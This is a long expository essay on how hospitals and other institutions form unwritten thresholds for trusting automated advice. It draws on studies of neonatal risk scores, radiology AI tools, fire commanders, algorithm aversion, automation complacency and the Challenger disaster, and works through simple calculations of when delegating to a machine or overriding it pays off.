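# How institutions build tacit judgment about when to delegate decisions to machines

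## Unwritten thresholds for handing decisions to machines, and how they form

Judges, clinicians, military officers and regulators have worked with automated advice for decades. Most of the systems they use are decision support systems, which give a score, an alert or a recommendation and leave the formal power to decide with a person. Any such arrangement has a delegation threshold, the point at which people accept the machine's output for a given kind of case, either as the decision itself or as a default that stands unless someone changes it. Some institutions write their thresholds down, but many leave them to their staff's tacit judgment, a skill in judging cases that people gain from experience and cannot fully state as rules.

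Nurses and doctors in one American neonatal intensive care unit used judgment of this kind on every shift. *Decoding Risk*, by the sociologist Claire Maiers (2016), describes how they read a monitoring system she calls Horizon, which turns an infant's vital signs into a score from 1 to 7 for the risk of a life-threatening infection within 24 hours. Maiers watched them for 60 hours and interviewed 11 of them. One clinician recalled telling a colleague who was alarmed that a baby's score had reached 3, "it goes to 3 every night, don't worry, it'll come back down." Another said she always asks herself, "do I believe Horizon in this kid or not?" They answered from what they knew of the infant, or from what the last shift had told them. They loosely described the method as learning a baby's trend, but the clinicians Maiers quotes give no figure for how far above its trend a score must rise before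 they believe it.

Maiers (2017), in *Predictive data and experiential knowledge in the neonatal intensive care unit*, reports that the score rarely gave clinicians their first warning. They more often checked it when something else already worried them. A high score then led them to start antibiotics, while a low one might lead them to hold off. Sometimes they misjudged it. One clinician remembered patients who had deteriorated while staff explained away a raised score or had grown used to it. Maiers describes how clinicians read the score but doesn't count how often they read it correctly, so the study doesn't show whether their threshold was a good one.

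### Knowledge that people cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes at length his example that people can pick a familiar face out of a million but usually cannot say how. Polanyi had already offered an explanation in a 1962 paper, where he argued that a person grasps a whole by relying on particulars without attending to them, and that a particular loses its meaning once the person attends to it alone. A nurse in Maiers's unit had much the same difficulty explaining what made her suspect illness, saying that sick babies "don't act like themselves."

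In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins separated three kinds of tacit knowledge, which stay unspoken for different reasons. Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could put into words but has not, perhaps because it is secret or because they do not realise that anyone else needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is a bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by living and working among the members. A baker's sense of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable is collective. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins says that people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do so for the collective kind. He adds that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has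 them.

Some thresholds are unwritten for no deep reason. A nurse who knows that a certain baby's score reaches 3 every night has relational knowledge, and could write it on the chart. It is much harder to write down how sick a premature infant must be to justify treatment.

Some of this tacit judgment may not count as knowledge. In the 1970s Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that no scientist managed it from written sources alone. Those who copied a working model gave their laser the short top lead it needed, without knowing that the length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that in such a case nobody knew anything about the lead, and the scientists had merely copied well. The same objection applies in wards and courtrooms, where staff may have a sound habit about a device without knowing the reason for it, and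 so cannot notice when that reason no longer holds.

### How an institution holds a threshold

Collins is more interested in what groups know than in individual insight, and a threshold can outlast everyone who helped form it. Training is the most obvious way to pass one on. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians about the automated readings that come with electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). Most did not trust the readings. A consultant in emergency medicine said that ignoring them is probably the first thing a trainee learns, and a junior doctor had heard the same advice in medical school.

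People also form unstated thresholds from colleagues' stories. The same junior doctor described a machine that printed "STEMI", the abbreviation for a serious kind of heart attack, on a tracing where the doctor could find no sign of one. "I was terrified," the doctor said. A threshold formed from such stories may be too strict, because a false alarm makes a better story than the many correct readings.

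Habits of checking take longer to form. *Three Years of Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring on the General Surgical Ward* gives nurses' accounts of a monitor their ward introduced in 2018. One nurse recalled that staff at first went to the patient at every alarm, even a clearly false one. By 2021 they looked first at the type of alarm. If the monitor showed no breathing, they checked oxygen saturation, heart rate and whether the patient was lying on one side, a position in which the device sometimes displayed no respiratory rate. This routine is already close to a written rule, and the study recommends teaching it.

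Blame can also affect when people delegate to machines. The clinicians in the electrocardiogram interviews assumed that they, not a computer, were responsible for what happens to a patient. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in machines, describes an experiment with operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another person, though the same controller ran the pump for both groups. The two groups decided on somewhat different grounds. One explanation the review reports is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine. If so, a hospital that punishes staff for following wrong alerts, but never for ignoring correct ones, will teach them to ignore alerts even if it never tells them to.

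Official documents can omit this kind of judgment. In *Implementing Evidence‐Based Practice in Critical Care Nursing*, nurses at two sites said they often sense trouble before the monitors register it, but the clinical governance manual at one site did not explicitly mention intuition. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* describes a unit where staff had no working standards for the patient monitors in their routine but still had a threshold for ignoring them, since they confirmed most alarms without doing anything further.

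### Degrees of delegation

People can hand decisions to machines to different degrees. The best-known scale comes from research on remotely operated undersea robots, in Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It has ten levels, and later writers usually cite it in a condensed form. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 upward it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterward. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

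Formally, delegation begins at level 6, where the machine's choice stands unless a person objects. A doctor who approves every suggestion without reading it is formally at level 5 but in practice at level 6 or 7, and the hospital may not know. In the other direction, a system designed as an early warning can end up being used as a second opinion, as Horizon was.

People tend to choose low levels of automation when the decision is theirs. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019), Lubars and Tan reduced the scale to four levels and asked American online workers how much AI help they would want with 100 tasks. No task had an average preference for full automation.

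### How trust forms and breaks

People can rely on a machine too much or too little, failures that Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse and disuse. Over-reliance is following a machine when it is wrong or unfit for the case, and psychologists call the tendency to do this automation bias. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a machine when following it would have led to a better decision. Calibrated reliance is relying on the machine more where it is more reliable. The number of overrides, or decisions that depart from the machine's recommendation, is not enough alone to distinguish these conditions, because an override can make the outcome better or worse.

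According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are the usual cause of under-reliance, and designers often set the alarm without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose 1 infant in 100 has an infection, and a monitor catches 90% of infections but also raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy infants. Among 1,000 infants, it will flag 9 of the 10 who are infected and 99 of the 990 who are not, so eleven alarms in twelve will be false. A nurse in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* compared the result to "the boy who cried wolf."

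Lee and See define trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour it encourages. A person can trust a system but not use it because they lack time or trust themselves more. Bonnie Muir, who did much of the early experimental work, used a theory of trust between people to predict that operators would base their trust first on a machine's predictability, then on its dependability, and finally on faith. Her later experiments with Neville Moray found the reverse order. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with faith and learned about its dependability and predictability by using it. Lee and See conclude that trust has no fixed stages and depends on whatever information people have. A newcomer's information is mostly hearsay. In one experiment they cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms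 occurred counteracted this effect.

Once people trust a machine, that trust changes slowly and unevenly. In experiments by Lee and Moray, a fault reduced trust most at first, and the effect then faded roughly as e^(−t/τ), where t is the time since the fault and τ measures how slowly a person's trust responds to the machine's performance. Their equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. Trust did not fully recover even after the machine improved. One likely reason is that operators who have taken over by hand no longer see how the machine would have performed, so under-reliance can perpetuate itself. Over-reliance also reinforces itself, because people watch a trusted machine less and so miss some of its faults. Operators with several tasks, including experienced pilots, often missed the failures of a highly reliable system, whereas operators who had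 nothing else to do caught almost all of them.

Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error, and that people will rely on a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand. Likewise, the clinicians could tolerate the error that raised the baby's score every night because they had learned to expect it.

People have more to learn about an AI system when it is general-purpose. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. Participants revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but at about half the rate Bayes' rule prescribes. They also carried those beliefs from one task to the next. Someone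 who ended one task 10 points more confident in the AI began the next 3 to 4 points more confident, even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks.

### The calculation behind a threshold

What would a person with full information do? Let e_m be the machine's error rate and e_h the human's, L_m and L_h the loss from each error, and c_m and c_h the cost of handling one case. Delegation pays when

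e_m × L_m + c_m < e_h × L_h + c_h

Suppose a person errs in 5% of cases, and each human error costs 100 while each machine error costs 200. Handling a case costs 2 by hand and 1 by machine. The person's average total cost is then 0.05 × 100 + 2 = 7 per case. The machine breaks even at an error rate of 3%, since 0.03 × 200 + 1 = 7. A machine that errs in 4% of cases is more accurate than the person but costs 9 per case, so the person should keep making the decision. If a machine error cost only 100, the break-even rate would be 6%, and the decision should go to the machine even if it were slightly less accurate than the person.

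A machine's error might do more harm than a person's because the machine may repeat it on every similar patient before anyone notices, or because the error may be so unlike human ones that the usual checks miss it. The loss per error is an average, since missing an infection and treating a healthy infant do different harm. Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman set out a fuller version in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, with separate probabilities for misses and false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions and benefit from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

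Hardly anyone on a ward has these numbers. People rely instead on an unwritten threshold, which may not account for all of them. In the survey by Lubars and Tan, willingness to delegate correlated with trust in the machine, but its correlation with the riskiness of the task was not statistically significant. The respondents were lay people, and each task drew about five answers per version of the survey, so this is weak evidence about professionals. Still, it is the pattern one would expect if people have an intuitive sense of e_m and neglect L_m.

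An institution's sense of e_m has to come from experience, and a run of cases without a failure is weaker evidence than it seems. If a machine fails independently with probability p on each case, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result, known as the rule of three, means that n cases without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a machine beats the 3% break-even rate therefore takes about 100 consecutive cases without an error, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The rule also assumes that someone notices the errors and that the machine stays the same throughout, which it does not if its maker keeps replacing it.

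If the baby's score reaches 3 on thirty nights and no infection follows, we can infer only that the chance of infection on such a night is below about 10%, which is not very reassuring when the infection can kill. Even that limit is too low, because one infant's nights are hardly independent of each other. A clinician who says not to worry must be drawing on other evidence too, such as experience with other infants and how this one looks and feeds. The main dispute is over how much that extra evidence is worth.

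### Four views

Some argue that institutions should give considerable weight to the judgment of people who have long worked with a machine, because they know things about its failures that no test or manual has captured. Sceptics reply that experience is a poor guide to machines, because intuition is reliable only in regular settings with prompt, clear feedback, and many people who use automated advice have neither. Others want institutions to replace individual judgment with a written threshold, based on the measured errors of people and machines and revised as the measurements change. Still others hold that some decisions need a person who can give reasons and answer for the result, however rarely the machine is wrong.

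## The case for judgment learned through use

The case for trusting experienced users begins with the fact that someone has to judge whether a rule covers the case at hand. A further rule could guide that judgment, but someone would have to apply that rule too, so eventually a person must recognise what the case is without a rule. Tests are also limited, because they measure a machine only on cases that someone thought to collect. Users meet the other cases, such as a patient with an odd history or a sensor that has slipped. After enough of these, they learn where the machine tends to fail, often before anyone has written it down. If so, an institution that sets its delegation thresholds from manuals and test scores alone is ignoring some of its best evidence.

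### Rules and the skill of applying them

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire commanders, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. One commander had ordered his men out of a building because he suspected the roof would collapse. His rule, to get out when the roof is about to fall, is easy to state but useless to someone who cannot tell when that is. The researchers looked for rules that a complete novice could safely have applied in these incidents and found none.

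Klein (1995) recalls in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* that fire commanders said they never made decisions, although the researchers had expected them to describe choosing between options. At 127 of the 156 points where they could have acted differently, the commanders recognised a familiar type of situation and did what that type calls for. They compared options in fewer than 12% of cases. Klein built his recognition-primed decision model on these interviews. At its simplest, a person matches the situation to a familiar type, and so knows what to expect, which signs to watch and what to do. If events go against the expectation, the person looks for another explanation. They may also imagine carrying out an action first, and change or drop it if it fails.

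A firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was wrong but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", while Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's small effect didn't match the pattern of a typical house fire. Someone who has worked with a machine for years might notice in the same way that its output doesn't fit the case.

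However, none of these commanders was judging a machine, and the study examined how they decided without testing whether they were right. In one of the fires it covered, an oil pumping station burned for nearly a week, on a scale the local firefighters had never seen. Recognition accounted for only 10 of the 22 decisions in that fire, and the commander eventually brought in consultants. A user's feel for a machine may be of similarly little help when the machine fails in a new way.

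Laboratories trying to build a new laser also found that written instructions were not enough. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how seven British laboratories set about building the laser after a Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. They learned by visiting or telephoning people who had a working one, or by exchanging staff with them. Even then their attempts often failed, because the experts did not know which features mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the job impossible, but a third built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

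Second-hand knowledge was no substitute for practice. Collins was told of two cases in which the teacher knew every detail of the design without ever having made such a laser, and neither pupil succeeded. A hospital may run into the same trouble if the vendor's trainer who introduces a new system has never used it on a ward.

Some of what the papers left out could have been written down but was kept secret. One scientist admitted to telling visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins also chose to study a new experimental field because tacit knowledge is unusually easy to see there. But Collins (2001) lists later studies that found tacit knowledge beyond lasers, in nuclear weapons development, biological procedures and veterinary surgery.

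### Published accuracy and daily practice

The most direct evidence about AI comes from a large American hospital. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how managers in its radiology department, most of them practising radiologists, decided whether to adopt five AI tools. The researchers followed them for 11 months in 2019, sitting in on 31 meetings and holding 22 interviews.

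The managers began with each tool's published accuracy, usually its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Developers compute it against "ground truth", the answers they treat as correct. For the brain tumour tool, which draws outlines, the managers used a similar measure of overlap.

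| Tool | Published score | Source of the "correct" answers | Outcome at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists' readings | Went forward |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | Outlines drawn by experts and approved by a neuroradiologist | Went forward |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one more | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Went forward |
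| Mammogram reading | 0.93 | Biopsies | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies or a diagnosis at one-year follow-up | Unclear |

The managers then tried the tools on the hospital's own cases, and all five tools disappointed them. One manager said "The segmentation is atrocious!" on seeing that the outline of a brain tumour included half the scalp.

To find out why, they compared the tools with how radiologists work. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and no information about the patient. In the study behind the mammogram tool, the developers had withheld earlier images from the radiologists so that both the radiologists and the tool would work from the same images, although in ordinary practice failing to look at earlier images counts as malpractice.

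Lebovitz and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is knowledge people can state and record, such as the diagnosis attached to an image. Know-how is the practical skill a radiologist uses to reach that diagnosis, including knowing what to look up, whom to ask and when to order another scan. The developers had trained and tested their tools on know-what alone. This matters more because the recorded diagnoses are uncertain. Radiologists often disagree about the same image, and in daily work they rely on know-how to become sure enough to act.

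This is good evidence that published accuracy can be a poor guide to how a tool will perform in a particular hospital, but weaker evidence that the radiologists knew better than the tools. The pilots mostly compared each tool with the opinions of one or two of the hospital's own experts, so a bad result could mean that the experts were wrong. The managers recognized this. One who was assessing the bone age tool said, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." The managers also first learned that something was wrong from a test, the pilot, and then drew on their experience to help explain it.

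Oddly, the two tools that stalled were the ones whose developers had used the firmest evidence, biopsies and follow-up. Radiologists can eventually learn whether a patient has breast cancer, so the managers knew that much better evidence was possible than their own pilots provided. No such check exists for bone age or tumour outlines, and the current methods are poor, so the managers thought even a flawed tool might help. In effect, they considered the consequences of a machine's errors as well as how often it made them, and they accepted errors from the chest tool because it only moved urgent cases up the queue and a radiologist would still read every image.

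### Learning where a machine fails

Radiologists who use AI tools every day learn some of their faults. For *Invisible to Machines* (2024), Anichini, Natali and Cabitza interviewed and observed radiologists between 2019 and 2020. Some of them used an AI tool for chest X-rays or another for mammograms. Users of the mammogram tool had found that it often scored surgical scars 9 or 10 out of 10 for suspicion of cancer. They knew which patients had had surgery, so they discounted those scores. A junior doctor using the chest tool thought it detected particular abnormalities well but missed "large entities", such as bronchial syndrome, that show up across the whole image.

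A hospital could write the lesson about scars on a card, or the manufacturer could add surgical history to the software. Other skills that Anichini and colleagues describe would be harder to write down. One radiologist judged a liver partly by a slight retraction along its lower edge, a habit he said had "no scientific value". Another sometimes ordered an extra scan because something about a patient didn't match, though he couldn't say what. The claim that no rule could capture what users know depends on examples like these, which are also the hardest to check.

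The same radiologists sometimes set aside their intuitions because of the tool. One said she felt she could skip an extra image she wanted of a small asymmetry if the tool had flagged nothing. When the tool flags a scar by mistake, users can recognize the false alarm from the patient's history. When it misses a cancer, nothing on the screen reveals the error, so a radiologist who dismisses her own doubt loses the only sign of it. Experience may therefore teach people to recognize a machine's false alarms much better than its misses.

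It also matters whether people form their own view before seeing the machine's. Some of the junior doctors closed the chest tool's window until they had read the image themselves. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, supports this practice. It reports that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to defer to it. They could still check its explanations against what they knew, whereas less experienced people might be persuaded by the explanation itself. The study's lead author, Orson Xu, says in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner." However, expertise in medicine is different from experience with a particular machine, and the argument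 for experienced users depends on both.

Clinicians might get that experience safely by watching an AI's work before trusting it, as they would with a new colleague. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers. A senior cardiologist would not fully trust an AI at first, and said it had to "prove that it works safely in our patients and in our hospital." Abu Assab and colleagues call this attitude "professional probation".

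Their trust also depended on the task. A neurologist trusted AI more to find patterns in images than to explain why a patient was not taking their medicine. Several pointed to local facts that a test done abroad could miss. One doctor said that antibiotic resistance differs between Jordan and the United States. A pharmacist noted that patients often take herbal remedies without telling anyone, so an AI cannot warn of interactions with them.

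Probation is a sensible policy, but these interviews cannot show that it works. Some participants were imagining tools they had never used. A general practitioner said, "I do not know what I would be trusting." A nurse said she could not evaluate an algorithm and would go by whether the hospital trusted it, so probation on her ward would depend on someone else monitoring the tool.

### The charge of protecting turf

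Professionals have an interest in saying that their skill cannot be put into words, because this makes them hard to replace and hard to check. Lebovitz and colleagues cite the sociologist Andrew Abbott's work on how professions protect their knowledge, and acknowledge that emphasizing know-how helps professions ward off rivals. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for doctors of a *JAMA* article, notes that aversion to algorithms appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among highly expert people. It also raises the possibility that supervision by doctors sometimes makes AI less accurate.

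Defenders of experienced judgment can reply that these professionals did not act as if they were only protecting their own roles. The American managers openly doubted their colleagues' readings and still took three of the five tools forward. One of these, the bone age tool, makes the reading itself and fills in the report. In Jordan, a pharmacist welcomed automatic warnings about drug interactions, and a radiologist was ready to use AI on chest scans while keeping a "hand still on the report".

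This reply shows that the resistance isn't general, but it doesn't rule out self-interest among the professionals. Reading bone age is tedious, and radiologists may be glad to lose it. The pharmacist who welcomed the warnings also wanted pharmacists to keep the decision about what to do next. But a radiologist who fears for her job may still be right about the scar. Her motives are a reason to check her judgment against patient outcomes, and the view leads to a prediction that institutions can check in the same way.

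### What the view predicts

If experienced users know things about a machine that its tests didn't reveal, their overrides should improve decisions. Suppose a machine makes a yes-or-no decision in 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong. A newcomer overrides it 60 times, correcting 25 errors but spoiling 35 good decisions, which leaves 50 errors. An experienced user overrides it 30 times, correcting 20 errors and spoiling 10 good decisions, which leaves 30. The experienced user corrects fewer errors but gets a better result because they know when not to override the machine.

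Here every error costs the same, so overriding pays only if more than half of the overrides are right. In general, let q be the share of overrides that are right, G the gain from correcting an error and H the harm from spoiling a good decision. Overriding pays when

q × G > (1 − q) × H, or equivalently q > H / (G + H)

If missing an infection is ten times as bad as treating a healthy infant, a nurse who overrides a reassuring score needs to be right only about one time in eleven. An institution that only counts how often its staff were wrong to overrule the machine could therefore discourage useful overrides.

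If this judgment is learned through use, an experienced radiologist who questions an AI result before using it, or a programmer with long practice in supervising coding agents, should do better than the machine alone and better than a newcomer with the same machine. The strong claim, that no rule could capture what they know, requires them also to do better than a newcomer who has a written list of the machine's known faults. If the newcomer with the list does as well as they do, their knowledge was real but unwritten, and the institution should write it down.

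## The case that experience is a poor guide to machines

Sceptics expect experienced users to do no better than the newcomer with the list, and sometimes worse than the machine alone. They cite seventy years of studies in which simple formulas usually predicted at least as well as trained professionals. They also argue that working with a machine seldom gives people the feedback they need to judge it, and that long use distorts their judgment in several known ways.

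### People against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl opened the dispute with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The book reviewed about 20 studies that each compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with a simple statistical formula at predicting outcomes such as college success or parole violations. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

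In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with clinicians' judgment. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the formula did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, while 65, nearly half, showed no difference. Because a formula is usually much cheaper than an expert, equal performance is still an argument for using it.

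Inconsistency explains much of the human disadvantage. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose 861 patients from their scores on a personality test. He then built a formula for each clinician that used only that clinician's way of weighing the scores, applied the same way every time. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

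Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. Defenders of experience have this kind of knowledge in mind. But anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and a broken leg almost settles the question. Few of the reasons people give for overruling a machine are that good. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions.

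Simple arithmetic shows how a reasonable person could make this mistake. Suppose a machine gets 40 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and an experienced user has a feeling of unease in 80% of those cases but in only 10% of the rest. That is an impressive instinct. It will warn her of 32 errors, but it will also trouble her in 96 cases where the machine is right, so three in four of her overrides will be mistakes. In general, if e is the machine's error rate, t the share of its errors that trouble her and f the share of its correct decisions that do, and if all errors cost the same, acting on the feeling pays only when

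t / f > (1 − e) / e

Her unease is 8 times as likely when the machine is wrong as when it is right. To justify overriding a machine that errs in 4% of cases, that ratio would have to be at least 24. For a machine that errs in 25% of cases, it only has to be 3, and her unease would be right nearly three times in four. A user who learned to trust her unease on a poor machine will therefore override a good one too often, even if her instinct is as sharp as ever. Evidence such as a broken leg has a far higher ratio than unease does.

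She may not notice the problem, because an unjustified exception feels the same as a justified one. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. He believed the statistics but felt just as certain about the next candidate, a feeling he named the illusion of validity.

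### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein, whose studies of fire commanders are among the best evidence for experienced judgment, spent several years working with Kahneman on the question of when to trust intuition. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

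Nurses who care for premature infants can meet both conditions, since an infection gives early signs and a blood test soon confirms or refutes their suspicion. Researchers who questioned such nurses about particular cases found cues the medical literature had not yet recorded, and turned them into a training programme. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful public clue.

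Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

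Someone skilled at judging patients need not be skilled at judging machines. Kahneman and Klein call this kind of uneven skill within a profession fractionated expertise, and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud. Likewise, a nurse may be excellent at judging an infant's condition but have little idea when a risk score is misleading.

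To satisfy the first condition, a machine's errors must follow a pattern that its user can see. The mammogram tool that mistook surgical scars for cancer meets this condition. But a tool that combines hundreds of weak signals may fail on images that look ordinary to a radiologist, leaving her no cue to learn.

The second condition is harder to meet. When a nurse starts antibiotics after a high score and the infant stays well, she cannot tell whether the score was a false alarm or the drugs worked. A judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have returned for trial. Accurate machines also leave their users few errors to learn from. Suppose a clinician handles 500 cases a year with a tool that errs in 4% of them, and promptly discovers a quarter of its errors. She learns of five errors a year, probably of several different kinds. If the error rate falls to 0.4%,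 she learns of one every two years.

### What long use does to the user

Lack of feedback would leave people merely ignorant about their machines. Sceptics think that use also pushes their judgment in particular directions.

People can become less willing to rely on a machine after they see it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast how well MBA students had done, using their applications, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, and compared their forecasts with a statistical model's. Some participants first watched the model forecast 10 or 15 cases and learned the right answer after each, while others saw a person's forecasts, or both, or neither. They then chose whether to stake their bonus on the model or on a person, usually themselves. The human forecasts contained 15–29% more error than the model's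 in the student task and 90–97% more in the airline task, so everyone should have chosen the model, but those who had watched it were less likely to. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model outperform the person. In three of the four studies with a comparison group, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it work.

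Participants lost confidence in the model partly because they had expected too much of it. In the largest study, those with no experience of the task expected the model to give the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, but it got only 6 right. They also expected far too much of people, but seeing human errors lowered their confidence in human forecasts much less.

Participants in this experiment saw at least ten forecasts, most of them wrong to some degree, although it is often cited to show that a single error destroys trust in a machine. The effect could also be modest. In the largest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, 55% of those who had watched it forecast chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not. The participants were students and online workers rather than professionals with years of practice. However, Dietvorst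 and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer advice from an algorithm, and they describe the older evidence of distrust as mixed. But they also cite studies in which people moved toward human judgment after seeing an algorithm err. These studies suggest that using a machine may make people less favorable to it, even when it is a good one.

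A machine that seldom fails can have the opposite effect. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates who were good at mathematics. He knew the right answers because he built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills. One group worked alone. The others had an AI tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time, and he told them how accurate theirs was. All the recruiters received feedback on 12 practice applications, then judged the other 32 without feedback.

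| Tool | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost always right | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect tools did worse because they stopped paying attention. His evidence is thinner than his title suggests. The one-point gap in accuracy could easily be chance, and the group with the weaker tool did better only on a score that also counted confidence, where the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Recruiters with the better tool, which was 85% accurate, also spent about as long on each application as those with no tool, so it seems more likely that the weaker tool made people look harder.

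Worse for experienced judgment, the table shows that recruiters using the 85% tool would have scored about 11 points higher if they had simply copied its recommendations. They departed from its advice roughly a quarter of the time, and introduced more errors than they corrected. The most experienced recruiters also seem to have gained less from the almost perfect tool than the others, though the groups were too small to be sure.

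Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows why a sensible person might stop checking a tool's answers. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and a careful check always gives the right answer but takes effort equivalent to losing 0.1. She will check only when the tool's chance of error is above 10%. If the tool has an 80% chance of being right in each case, she checks every case and makes no mistakes. If it has a 95% chance, she checks none and gets 5% wrong. Her average payoff rises from 0.9 to 0.95, but her employer may not be better off if each error harms the firm more than it harms her.

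The experiment took each recruiter about an hour, so it shows how people respond to a tool's quality but gives little evidence of how years of success with a tool affect them. The fact that experienced pilots missed a reliable system's failures is better evidence of that.

A whole institution's standards can drift as well. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found damage to these rings on earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the managers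 were mostly following their own procedures, and no single step looked reckless to the people who took it.

Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a chance of disaster as high as one in eight per flight. Hospital staff who skip a second check on a busy night, and then on ordinary nights because nothing went wrong, are relying on the same kind of record.

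But Vaughan chose a case that ended in catastrophe. Institutions relax many rules without harm, and some of those rules were too strict. The surgical nurses who stopped running to every alarm may have learned something true about their monitor or may have drifted, and either would have felt the same to them.

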